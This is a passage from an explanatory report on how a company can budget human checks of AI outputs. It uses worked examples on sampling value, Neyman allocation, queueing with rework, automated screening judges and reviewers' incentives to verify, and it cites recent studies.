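- **One error found:** 50 × 0.0025 × 0.9975⁴⁹ = 11.1% at the low rate, and 50 × 0.0275 × 0.9725⁴⁹ = 35.1% at the high rate.
- **Two or more found:** the remaining 0.7% and 40.1%.

Bayes' rule combines these chances with the managers' original belief:

| Errors found in 50 checks | Updated chance that the rate is 5.5% | Net gain from checking one more change |
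|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | −$13.50 |
| 1 | 26% | −$2 |
| 2 or more | 86% | $28 |

The company should therefore check the other 1,950 changes only if reviewers find at least two errors in the sample. If they do and the error rate is high, checking the rest gains the company 1,950 × $35 = $68,250. This has a probability of 0.1 × 40.1%, so it adds about $2,740 to the expected value. If they find at least two errors but the rate is low, checking the rest loses the company 1,950 × $15 = $29,250. This has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7%, so it subtracts about $190. The information from the sample is therefore worth about $2,550, or $2,050 after subtracting the sample's net cost of $500.

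This is far below the $7,000 for perfect information, mainly because a sample of 50 misses a high error rate 60% of the time. Larger samples miss it less often but cost more:

| Checks in the sample | Check the rest if reviewers find | Value of the information | Net cost of the sample | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 or more | $1,850 | $250 | $1,600 |
| 50 | 2 or more | $2,550 | $500 | $2,050 |
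| 100 | 2 or more | $4,410 | $1,000 | $3,410 |
| 200 | 3 or more | $5,420 | $2,000 | $3,420 |
| 500 | 6 or more | $5,180 | $5,000 | $180 |

Samples of 100 to 200 checks work about equally well, but a sample of 500 uses up almost all of its benefit. The company can also sample in stages. If it finds one error in the first 50 checks, there is a 26% chance that the error rate is the high one. That is just below the 30% above which checking everything is worthwhile, so it would make sense to check another batch before deciding.

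The calculation assumes the company can buy more reviewer time when it discovers a problem. If it is limited to its current 20,000 minutes, the information is worth much less, because code checks would have to replace spreadsheet checks worth $2 a minute. Even at an error rate of 5.5%, checking code is worth only $2.75 a minute, so moving all 10,000 spreadsheet minutes to code would gain $7,500. Perfect information would then be worth 10% of that, or $750 a month. A sample of 50 would cost a net $1,500, because it would take 1,000 minutes away from spreadsheets.

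### How many random checks does a reliable domain need?

The value of this information usually justifies a few random checks even in a domain that seems reliable. The right number depends on how sure the company is, how much an error costs and how long the result will stay useful:

| Change to the code example | Value of perfect information | Net cost of 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7,000 | $500 |
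| The chance of the high rate is 1%, not 10% | $700 | $725 |
| An error costs $3,000, not $2,000 | $12,500 | $250 |
| The error rate will stay the same for six months | $42,000 | $500 |

If the managers are 99% sure of the low rate, even perfect information about one month isn't worth the cost of 50 checks. If the rate will last six months, a single sample of about 300 changes is worth roughly $35,000 after costs, compared with about $15,000 for a sample of 50. The 40 code changes a month that the company might check as a deterrent would also bring a net gain of about $1,700 in the original example.

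An AI system's error rate often changes within six months because the system itself changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked word probabilities at 189 online access points to AI models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Two providers would not share details when asked. A change in a model's word probabilities may not affect its error rate, but a company can't count on hearing about the changes that do.

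A better model can also fail where the old one succeeded. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. Sheng and Lu tested whether signs such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's word probabilities could predict these failures. Some signs helped, but none worked best for every task and update, and combining them rarely improved on the best single one. After an update, a company therefore needs to check some outputs at random as well as the suspicious ones.

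An update may also affect some domains and not others. In a small manual test of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login functions stayed stable from one model to the next, while tasks that required data in a fixed format often broke. A company that sampled only its most stable domain after an update could miss the problem.

A company should record the model's name when it samples, but the name doesn't reveal every change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that made its work worse. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and one told the model to write less. Each affected different users at different times. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests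 did not reproduce the problems.

Regular random checks can reveal changes that nobody announces. Suppose a silent change raises the error rate in code from 0.5% to 5.5%. If reviewers check 50 random code changes a month and raise the alarm when they find two errors in a month, they will notice after 2.5 months on average, or after 1.3 months with 100 checks. Each month of delay costs the company $70,000 that full checking would have saved.

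Gibbs and colleagues show mathematically why a very low rate of random checks is risky. For their simplest method, they prove a limit on how far the share of errors that escape can be from its target:

**largest gap from the target = (1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors so far**

Here γ is the chance of a random check on an output the method would otherwise trust, and η sets how far the confidence threshold moves after each error. If the chance of a random check is 2%, 1/γ is 50. An AI that makes 10 code errors a month would then need 500 errors, or more than four years, for the term containing 1/γ alone to fall to 10 percentage points. Halving the rate of random checks doubles that term. This is a worst case, and the method usually does better.

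They also prove that learning only from checked outputs is slow. The worst-case shortfall from the ideal policy shrinks no faster than the cube root of the number of outputs grows, so halving it takes at least eight times as many outputs. Halving the error of an ordinary estimate takes only four times as many. In their most efficient method, the share of outputs checked at random shrinks at the same cube-root rate. A company with eight times the output can therefore halve that share, but it still makes four times as many random checks.

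### What if many errors have the same cause?

*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) distinguishes systematic errors, which share a cause, from random ones. If a system misses a medical term because its dictionary lacks the word, adding the word corrects every such error, but no single fix corrects the errors caused by unusual misspellings. Finding one systematic error can therefore prevent far more harm than that error would cause alone.

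In an example from *Grouping the Stochastic Machine* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 failed the same programming task five times out of five. The program was supposed to report when a number was too large, but each time the model stored the number in a format that couldn't hold large values, so the program reported that the input wasn't a number. The model passed every time when given one added rule, which was to use a larger format first and check the range afterwards.

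In the code example, suppose the high error rate of 5.5% consists of the usual 0.5% plus 5% from a single cause, such as a date format the AI misreads. When reviewers find an error, they work out its cause and spend $500 searching the other changes for the same mistake. If the search catches every case, it prevents 1,950 × 5% × $2,000 = $195,000 in losses.

At the high rate, each check has a 5% × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of finding an error from this cause, so 50 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.975⁵⁰ = 72%. The sample is then worth 0.1 × 72% × $195,000, or about $14,000, less about $90 for searches, including those that find nothing. That is more than five times the earlier $2,550. It also exceeds the $7,000 for perfect information, which was calculated as if the only response to a high error rate were to read every change.

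The gain depends on how many errors share a cause. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, tested this with five small open models and four kinds of output, such as code and summaries that must not reveal private data. They used another AI to write short programs that each recognise one pattern of error, such as calling a function that doesn't exist. The top three patterns covered from 0% to 75.5% of a model's faulty outputs, depending on the model and the kind of output. A compiler or another program could detect all of these errors, so the shares may be different for errors such as a misread contract clause.

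Kim and colleagues also tested whether patterns learned from one model fit the others. In one programming language, the patterns caught 69% of the errors of the model they came from but only 24% of other models' errors. For private data in summaries, the figures were 83% and 68%. When a company changes models, its list of known mistakes may therefore become much less useful.

Reviewers can learn more from each check by recording why an error happened as well as correcting it. Anthropic found one of its three problems by removing lines from the model's instructions and testing the effect of each. A line telling the model to write less had lowered its score on one evaluation by 3%, and removing that line fixed the problem for every user. Reviewers learn much less from the second error with a known cause than from the first, so once the company has looked into a cause, it should direct the checks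 it makes for learning at outputs where that cause is absent.

### Why do catching errors and measuring them need different samples?

Ranking domains by value per minute is a good way to catch errors, but it doesn't measure them well because reviewers get no evidence about the domains they never reach.

The classic rule for measurement comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Suppose a company wants the most accurate estimate of several quantities for a given cost. With m checks in a domain, the variance of the estimated error rate is A / m, where A measures how much the results of individual checks vary. For checks that either find an error or don't, A is p × (1 − p). One more check reduces the variance by about A / m². If w is the importance of accuracy in the domain and c is the cost of a check, the gain per dollar is w × A / (c × m²). The best plan makes this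 gain equal in every domain, which gives the square-root rule:

**m is proportional to √(w × A / c)**

Suppose the invented company sets aside 2,000 minutes for standard-length checks to estimate the total loss it would expect if it checked nothing. We assume these checks find every error. Any mistake in the estimate of a domain's error rate is multiplied by n × s in the loss estimate, so w is (n × s)².

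| Domain | Checks to catch errors | Checks to measure the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0 | 7 |
| Spreadsheets | 0 | 20 |
| Contract summaries | 100 | 53 |
| Code changes | 0 | 31 |

Code gets no time under the first plan and almost a third of it under the second, because the company produces many code changes and each error is expensive. Sampling 2.5% of every domain would also take 2,000 minutes, but would need about 2.6 times as long to reach the same precision.

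The US tax agency, the IRS, audits some tax returns because it expects to recover money from them, and a separate random sample of about 15,000 a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate ways of combining the two aims, with 600 audits a year.

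| How the simulated agency chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Scatter of the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted recovery | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted recovery, plus 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| By chance, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

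Choosing the most promising returns recovered over three times as much as choosing at random, but it gave a misleading estimate of unpaid tax. The third method avoids this bias by weighting each result according to the return's known chance of selection. The differences in recovery among the first three methods could be due to chance.

Henderson and colleagues prefer the third method because US agencies often need estimates that are right on average. But the third method's individual estimates vary widely, and a company that needs one usable figure might do better with the second. When bias and scatter are both counted, the second method's estimate was typically off by about 10% and the third's by about 31%. The invented company could make a similar compromise by spending 90% of its checking time on catching errors and 10% on random checks in every domain.

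### Can a company learn where to check while it checks?

To apply Neyman's rule, the company has to know how much the results vary in each domain before it takes the sample it would use to estimate that variation. A small pilot study could provide a first estimate, but the estimate may be poor, and the company has to decide how much of the budget to use for the pilot.

In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) propose a policy that learns as it collects a limited number of human answers, which they call labels. They combine these labels with cheap AI predictions, using a version of prediction-powered inference, to estimate the average human answer to many questions. A question's difficulty, A, is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If they knew every difficulty, they would follow the square-root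 rule.

Since they don't, the policy starts with three labels per question and then repeats three steps:

1. For each question, estimate the difficulty from the labels so far and add a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as labels accumulate.
2. Multiply the sum by the question's importance, and divide by the cost of a label times the square of the number of labels it already has.
3. Get the next label for the question with the highest result, and update its estimate.

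Suppose two questions have difficulties of 4 and 1 and ten labels each. Ignoring the bonus, the results are 4 / 100 = 0.04 and 1 / 100 = 0.01, so the harder question gets the next label. It keeps getting them until it has about twice as many as the other. The bonus protects questions that look easy only because of a few lucky labels. The policy never abandons a question, because labeling the others lowers their results until that question's result is the highest again. Ye and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from not knowing the difficulties in advance shrinks quickly as the budget grows.

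In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 labels, each allocation was scored by the expected squared error of its estimates, given the true difficulties and the number of labels each question received. The policy's expected error was 3.4% above that of an ideal plan that knew the difficulties, while equal allocation, which gives every question the same number of labels, was 36.4% above it. The policy needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than equal allocation to reach the same actual error.

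The second test used real survey data from 68 multiple-choice questions and more than 2,000 respondents. GPT-4.1-mini predicted the answers by responding as a "digital twin" of each person. Here the policy saved at most 4.5% of the labels. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, equal allocation gave smaller errors than the policy.

Part of the difference is that the survey left less to gain. Equal allocation was only about 10% above the ideal there, because the questions varied less in difficulty. The hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest, but under the square-root rule it needs only about three times as many labels. In the simulation, the underlying variation could differ by a factor of 55 between questions, before counting differences in the AI's accuracy. When Ye and colleagues made the survey questions differ in importance, cost and difficulty together,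 the policy's error was up to 40% below that of equal allocation.

The policy also made mistakes on the survey's 25 yes-or-no questions. If the first few people all answer yes to a question, the estimated variation falls to zero, so the policy collects few more labels for that question even though its estimate may be far off. Ye and colleagues found that a larger uncertainty bonus or a more cautious estimate of the variation reduces this problem. With 2,000 labels, the policy's actual error was 8% higher than its score predicted, compared with 2.6% for equal allocation.

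Checks for AI errors also have yes-or-no results, and most find no error. If the company used the policy to measure its error rates and started with three code checks, it would find no errors at least 97% of the time, and would then estimate the variation as zero. It would be safer to start with a larger sample in each domain, or to assume some minimum error rate until the checks rule it out. But the company already knows that a contract error costs 100 times as much as an error in a letter, so it can include that difference in the square-root rule before making its first check.

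## What changes when reviewers are overloaded or do not bear the cost of errors?

The invented company's plan assumes that reviewers always have 20,000 minutes a month and carry out the checks as planned. They may have less time if the errors they miss create more work for them later. They may also skip checks if checking takes effort and somebody else bears the consequences of the errors.

### What happens when missed errors come back as work?

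Suppose each contract error the reviewers miss later takes them five hours to fix. With 20-minute checks, they miss 12 contract errors a month, so rework takes up 3,600 of their 20,000 minutes. In that time they could have checked 240 spreadsheets and prevented $7,200 in losses. The severity of a contract error already includes the reviewers' pay for the repair, at $1 a minute. While the team is short of time, the company should count those minutes at $2 each instead, because each minute spent checking spreadsheets would prevent $2 in losses.

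Rework also means skipping checks frees less time than it seems. Skipping a contract check saves 20 minutes now but adds an average of 0.08 × 0.7 × 300 = 16.8 minutes of rework later, for a net saving of about 3 minutes. If fixing a contract error took more than about six hours, skipping checks would leave the team with less time than doing them.

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo build this effect into a model of a waiting line. Tasks arrive at random and one team handles them in turn, either by hand or by reviewing an AI draft. In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each draft, and 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and returns as rework, which takes 140 minutes on average. The average time per task is therefore 30 + 0.15 × 140 = 51 minutes, nine minutes less than by hand.

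### Why can waits get longer when tasks get faster?

The average time a new task waits before anyone starts on it follows from a standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. With T for the hours a task takes:

**average wait = arrivals per hour × average(T²) / (2 × (1 − arrivals per hour × average(T)))**

The wait depends on the square of T because long tasks cause delay in two ways. A three-hour task is three times as likely as a one-hour task to be under way when a new task arrives, and the new task then waits three times as long on average. In the example, AI lowers the average of T from 1 to 0.85, but the occasional long repair raises the average of T² from 1.1 to about 1.6.

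| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes |

AI lengthens the wait when the team has time to spare and shortens it when the team is close to its limit. Bartolucci and Vivo call the gap between faster tasks and longer waits the variance wedge. It does little harm in this example because the time AI saves on the task itself roughly offsets the longer wait. At 0.5 tasks an hour, a task takes about 93 minutes from arrival to completion with or without AI, and AI adds no more than about a minute to the total at any arrival rate. The harm would be greater if repairs were rarer and longer, or if work arrived in bursts.

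To use the formula, a company has to follow tasks after they leave the team and record whether they come back. The average of T² is the hardest quantity to measure, because rare repairs largely determine it.

### When does AI relieve an overloaded team?

If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour and each takes an hour by hand, the team faces 66 minutes of work every hour and the queue grows without end. AI can help only if

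**review time + chance that an error escapes × rework time < time by hand**

This holds in the example, since 51 minutes is less than 60. The team also has to use AI for enough of its tasks. With H for the minutes a task takes by hand and A for the minutes with AI, the smallest share that stops the queue from growing is

**share = (arrivals per hour × H − 60) / (arrivals per hour × (H − A))**

Here the required share is 6 / 9.9, or 61%. If 1.2 tasks arrived per hour, no share would be enough, because the team would face 61 minutes of work per hour even if it used AI on every task.

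If the team records its review time but not its rework, AI tasks seem to take 30 minutes, and the formula gives a share of 18%. At that share, the team would still face 64 minutes of work per hour. If customers or another department do the repairs instead, the team's queue does shrink, but the company has only shifted the work to them.

A queue that has stopped growing can still be long. With 1.1 arrivals per hour and AI used on every task, the average wait is almost 14 hours.

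### Why do overloaded reviewers check less?

A minute spent checking one draft delays every task behind it, at a cost θ. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a draft is worth checking only if its chance of containing an error exceeds θ / (s × κ), where κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. This is the threshold from Koopman's search theory, with θ in place of the shadow price. As the queue grows, θ rises, so reviewers check fewer drafts and spend less time on each.

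In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common. Reviewing them takes longer, which lengthens the queue and raises θ. The lowest chance of error that justifies a check rises from 11% to 33%. For a draft with a 40% chance of an error, the best review time falls from about 40 minutes to 6. Reviewers check less just as the drafts get worse because that is the most efficient way to work given the queue, not because they are careless or biased.

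The invented company would see the same effect if its output doubled at the end of a quarter. Reviewers would then spend the whole budget on the 1,000 contract summaries, at 20 minutes each instead of 36. They would catch 70% of the errors rather than 89%, and the number they miss would rise about fivefold, from about 4.5 to 24.

The last minute spent on each summary would be worth $7.22, compared with $2.72 in a normal month. The company would gain about $4.50 for every minute of checking it could postpone to a quieter month, less the cost of the delay. If some clients don't need their summaries until then, extending their deadlines is better than shortening the checks. A manager who judges reviewers by how quickly they clear the queue encourages them to shorten the checks instead.

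### When should an automated judge screen outputs first?

Another way to relieve reviewers is to let an automated judge reject bad outputs before people see them. The two-threshold rule described earlier treats each output separately, but Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, ask how much to screen to complete as many tasks as possible when AI systems, judges and people all have limited capacity. Outputs that a judge or a person rejects go back to an AI system, which tries again.

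In their example, 30% of AI outputs are wrong. The judge rejects 80% of the wrong ones, but also 10% of the correct ones. Suppose the AI systems can produce 100 outputs an hour and the judge can screen 90. The model then gives these results:

| Reviews people can do per hour | Completed with no screening | Completed with as much screening as possible | Best share to screen | Completed at the best share |
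|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 46 | 100% | 46 |
| 80 | 56 | 64 | 65% | 65 |
| 100 | 70 | 64 | 0% | 70 |

When people can do only 50 reviews an hour, screening makes each review more productive, because 91% of the outputs that reach them are correct instead of 70%. When they can review everything, screening only wastes AI capacity that could have gone to new tasks, because the judge sends 6 correct outputs an hour back for rework. At 80 reviews an hour, the best plan uses only part of the judge's capacity. In an office where another AI draft costs a few cents, AI capacity is rarely the limit, so screening as much as possible is usually right.

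The scarce resource also determines which domain should get a limited judge. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge, whose approvals are correct 95% of the time, with a lenient one, whose approvals are correct 85% of the time, but 28% of the strict judge's rejections are mistaken, compared with 16% of the lenient one's. The domain with the strict judge should come first when people are scarce, and the domain with the lenient judge when AI capacity is scarce. In between, screening some of each can be best.

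In simulations, the queue for human review grew without limit if AI systems started a new task whenever they had room, even when the right share was chosen for screening. Capping the number of tasks in progress kept the queues short, which supports Naito's proposal to limit the inflow.

These results assume that reviewers never miss an error, and the advice can change if they do. Suppose reviewers catch only 70% of the errors they see and can do 100 reviews an hour. Without screening, they would see 30 wrong outputs an hour and pass 9 of them. With as much screening as possible, they would see about 8 and pass 2 or 3. Screening would therefore reduce output by about 6 completed tasks an hour and stop 6 or 7 more errors, provided that the reviewers and the judge don't miss the same ones. For contract summaries, where an error costs $5,000, screening is worthwhile even when reviewers have time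 to read everything.

### What if the person checking bears little of the loss?

So far, reviewers have wanted what the company wants. Huang and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and how much effort to spend verifying the AI's work. With P for the chance that the result is right and C for the worker's effort, the payoffs are

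- **worker: b × P − l × (1 − P) − C**
- **institution: B × P − L × (1 − P) − ξ × C**

The worker gains b from a success and loses l from a failure. The institution gains a larger amount, B, from a success and loses a larger amount, L, from a failure, and it bears only a fraction ξ of the cost of the worker's effort. The worker chooses whatever maximizes their own payoff, and that choice also affects the institution's payoff.

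An employee of the invented company uses AI to write contract summaries and has to check them. A 20-minute check costs the employee $20 in effort. An error that reaches a client costs the company and the client $5,000, but the employee loses only $500 in bonus and reputation. With an error rate of 8%, a check saves the employee 0.08 × 0.7 × $500 = $28 on average, so the employee checks every summary.

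Then a better AI system halves the error rate from 8% to 4%. This is below the employee's break-even rate of 5.7%, which is ten times the company's. A check now saves the employee only $14, so the employee stops checking. The number of summaries that reach clients with an error rises from 12 to 20 of the 500 produced each month, and the monthly loss rises from $60,000 to $100,000.

The switch is this abrupt because the check has a fixed length. If the employee could shorten it gradually, and detection followed the exponential curve, about 3.3% of summaries would go out with an error both before and after the improvement. That is still ten times the share the company would want at $1 a minute. In the basic version of Huang and colleagues' model, verification also falls gradually to zero, and the sudden change is from working by hand to using AI. When Huang and colleagues assume that the first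 moments of checking are expensive or unproductive, verification stops suddenly too.

### How can better AI lower the quality an institution receives?

Switching from manual work to AI can do similar harm. The next table uses the payoffs from Huang and colleagues' main example (b = 8, l = 6, B = 14, L = 12, ξ = 0.3) for a worker who is quick at the task but so poor at spotting AI errors that checking isn't worth the effort.

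| How the worker does the task | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Unchecked AI that is right 65% of the time | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Unchecked AI that is right 70% of the time | 70% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

With the weaker AI, the worker does the task by hand and the institution gets 7.2, but with the better AI, the worker hands the task over and the institution gets 6.2. The worker switches once the AI is right 68% of the time, but the institution gains from the switch only above 74%. Between 68% and 74%, the institution would be better off if the worker had no AI.

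A colleague who is just as quick by hand but much better at verification would use the same 70% AI differently. They would catch 58% of its errors and succeed 83% of the time, and the institution would get 9.3. The tool therefore widens the gap between the two workers, even though both judge their own interests correctly.

These payoffs are illustrative. Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on 17 cases without AI and 15 with it, while the AI alone matched them on 14. The two-case difference between the clinician's results could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

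An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, which Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*, provides more direct support. Some recruiters received a better AI system than others. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse one stayed more alert. This fits the model, but automation bias could produce the same behaviour.

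### Which remedies could work?

The obvious remedy is to pay people for correct work, but such pay becomes expensive as AI improves. The employee's $20 check changes the result only when the AI has made an error and the employee finds it. A bonus for each correct summary therefore has to be at least

**bonus = effort cost of a check / (p × q)**

The pay needed to keep up a reviewer's effort can rise from $357 at an AI error rate of 8% to $2,857 at 1%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports the same pattern in research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that the pay needed for any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors disappear. This holds for every payment rule based only on accuracy, including random spot checks and comparisons with a colleague's answers.

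The proof assumes that an employer can't fine workers for mistakes, since fines could replace some of the bonus. The company no longer wants the checks once the error rate falls to its own break-even rate of about 0.6%, but the bonus becomes unaffordable long before that.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one a worker corrects. If the company plants errors in 5% of the summaries, a bonus of $571 makes a check worth 0.05 × 0.7 × $571 = $20 to the employee, however rare the AI's own errors are. For 500 summaries, the bonuses cost about $10,000 a month, and at the original error rate of 8%, the checks prevent $140,000 in losses.

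Planting errors works only if employees can't tell them from real ones. Planted errors tend to be easier to find, so an employee might learn to skim for changed dates and never look for missing clauses. The company could reuse real errors from past work, as Yin and colleagues suggest, but it would need enough of them.

An employer can also pay for the checking itself. When Huang and colleagues add a small reward for verification effort, more workers verify, though the weak verifier in the table still doesn't. The employer has to be able to observe the effort, and a record that someone had a contract open for 36 minutes doesn't prove that they read it. Giving the worker a larger share of the benefit from success can leave the institution worse off. To get the weak verifier to work by hand again, the institution would have to give up 6 of the 14 units it gains from each success, which would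 reduce its payoff to 2.7, below the 6.2 it gets from unchecked AI.

Training people to verify addresses the cause more directly. In Huang and colleagues' example, that training is usually a cheaper way to bring a worker up to standard than teaching them to do manual work faster. The comparison assumes that a unit of either skill costs the same to teach, but the units are arbitrary.

Overload can undo these remedies. For example, a bonus can't help an employee who has ten minutes for a check that takes 20. When Huang and colleagues limit a worker's time, manual work and careful checking can both become impossible, which pushes workers towards using AI without checking it, even when they would rather not.

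The company can look for both problems by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch in busy and quiet weeks. If they catch far fewer in busy weeks, they probably need more time. If they catch few even in quiet weeks, they may lack the skill or a reason to look. The company could find out which by offering the bonus to half of them. With 40 planted errors, the estimated detection chance is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the comparison would take several months.
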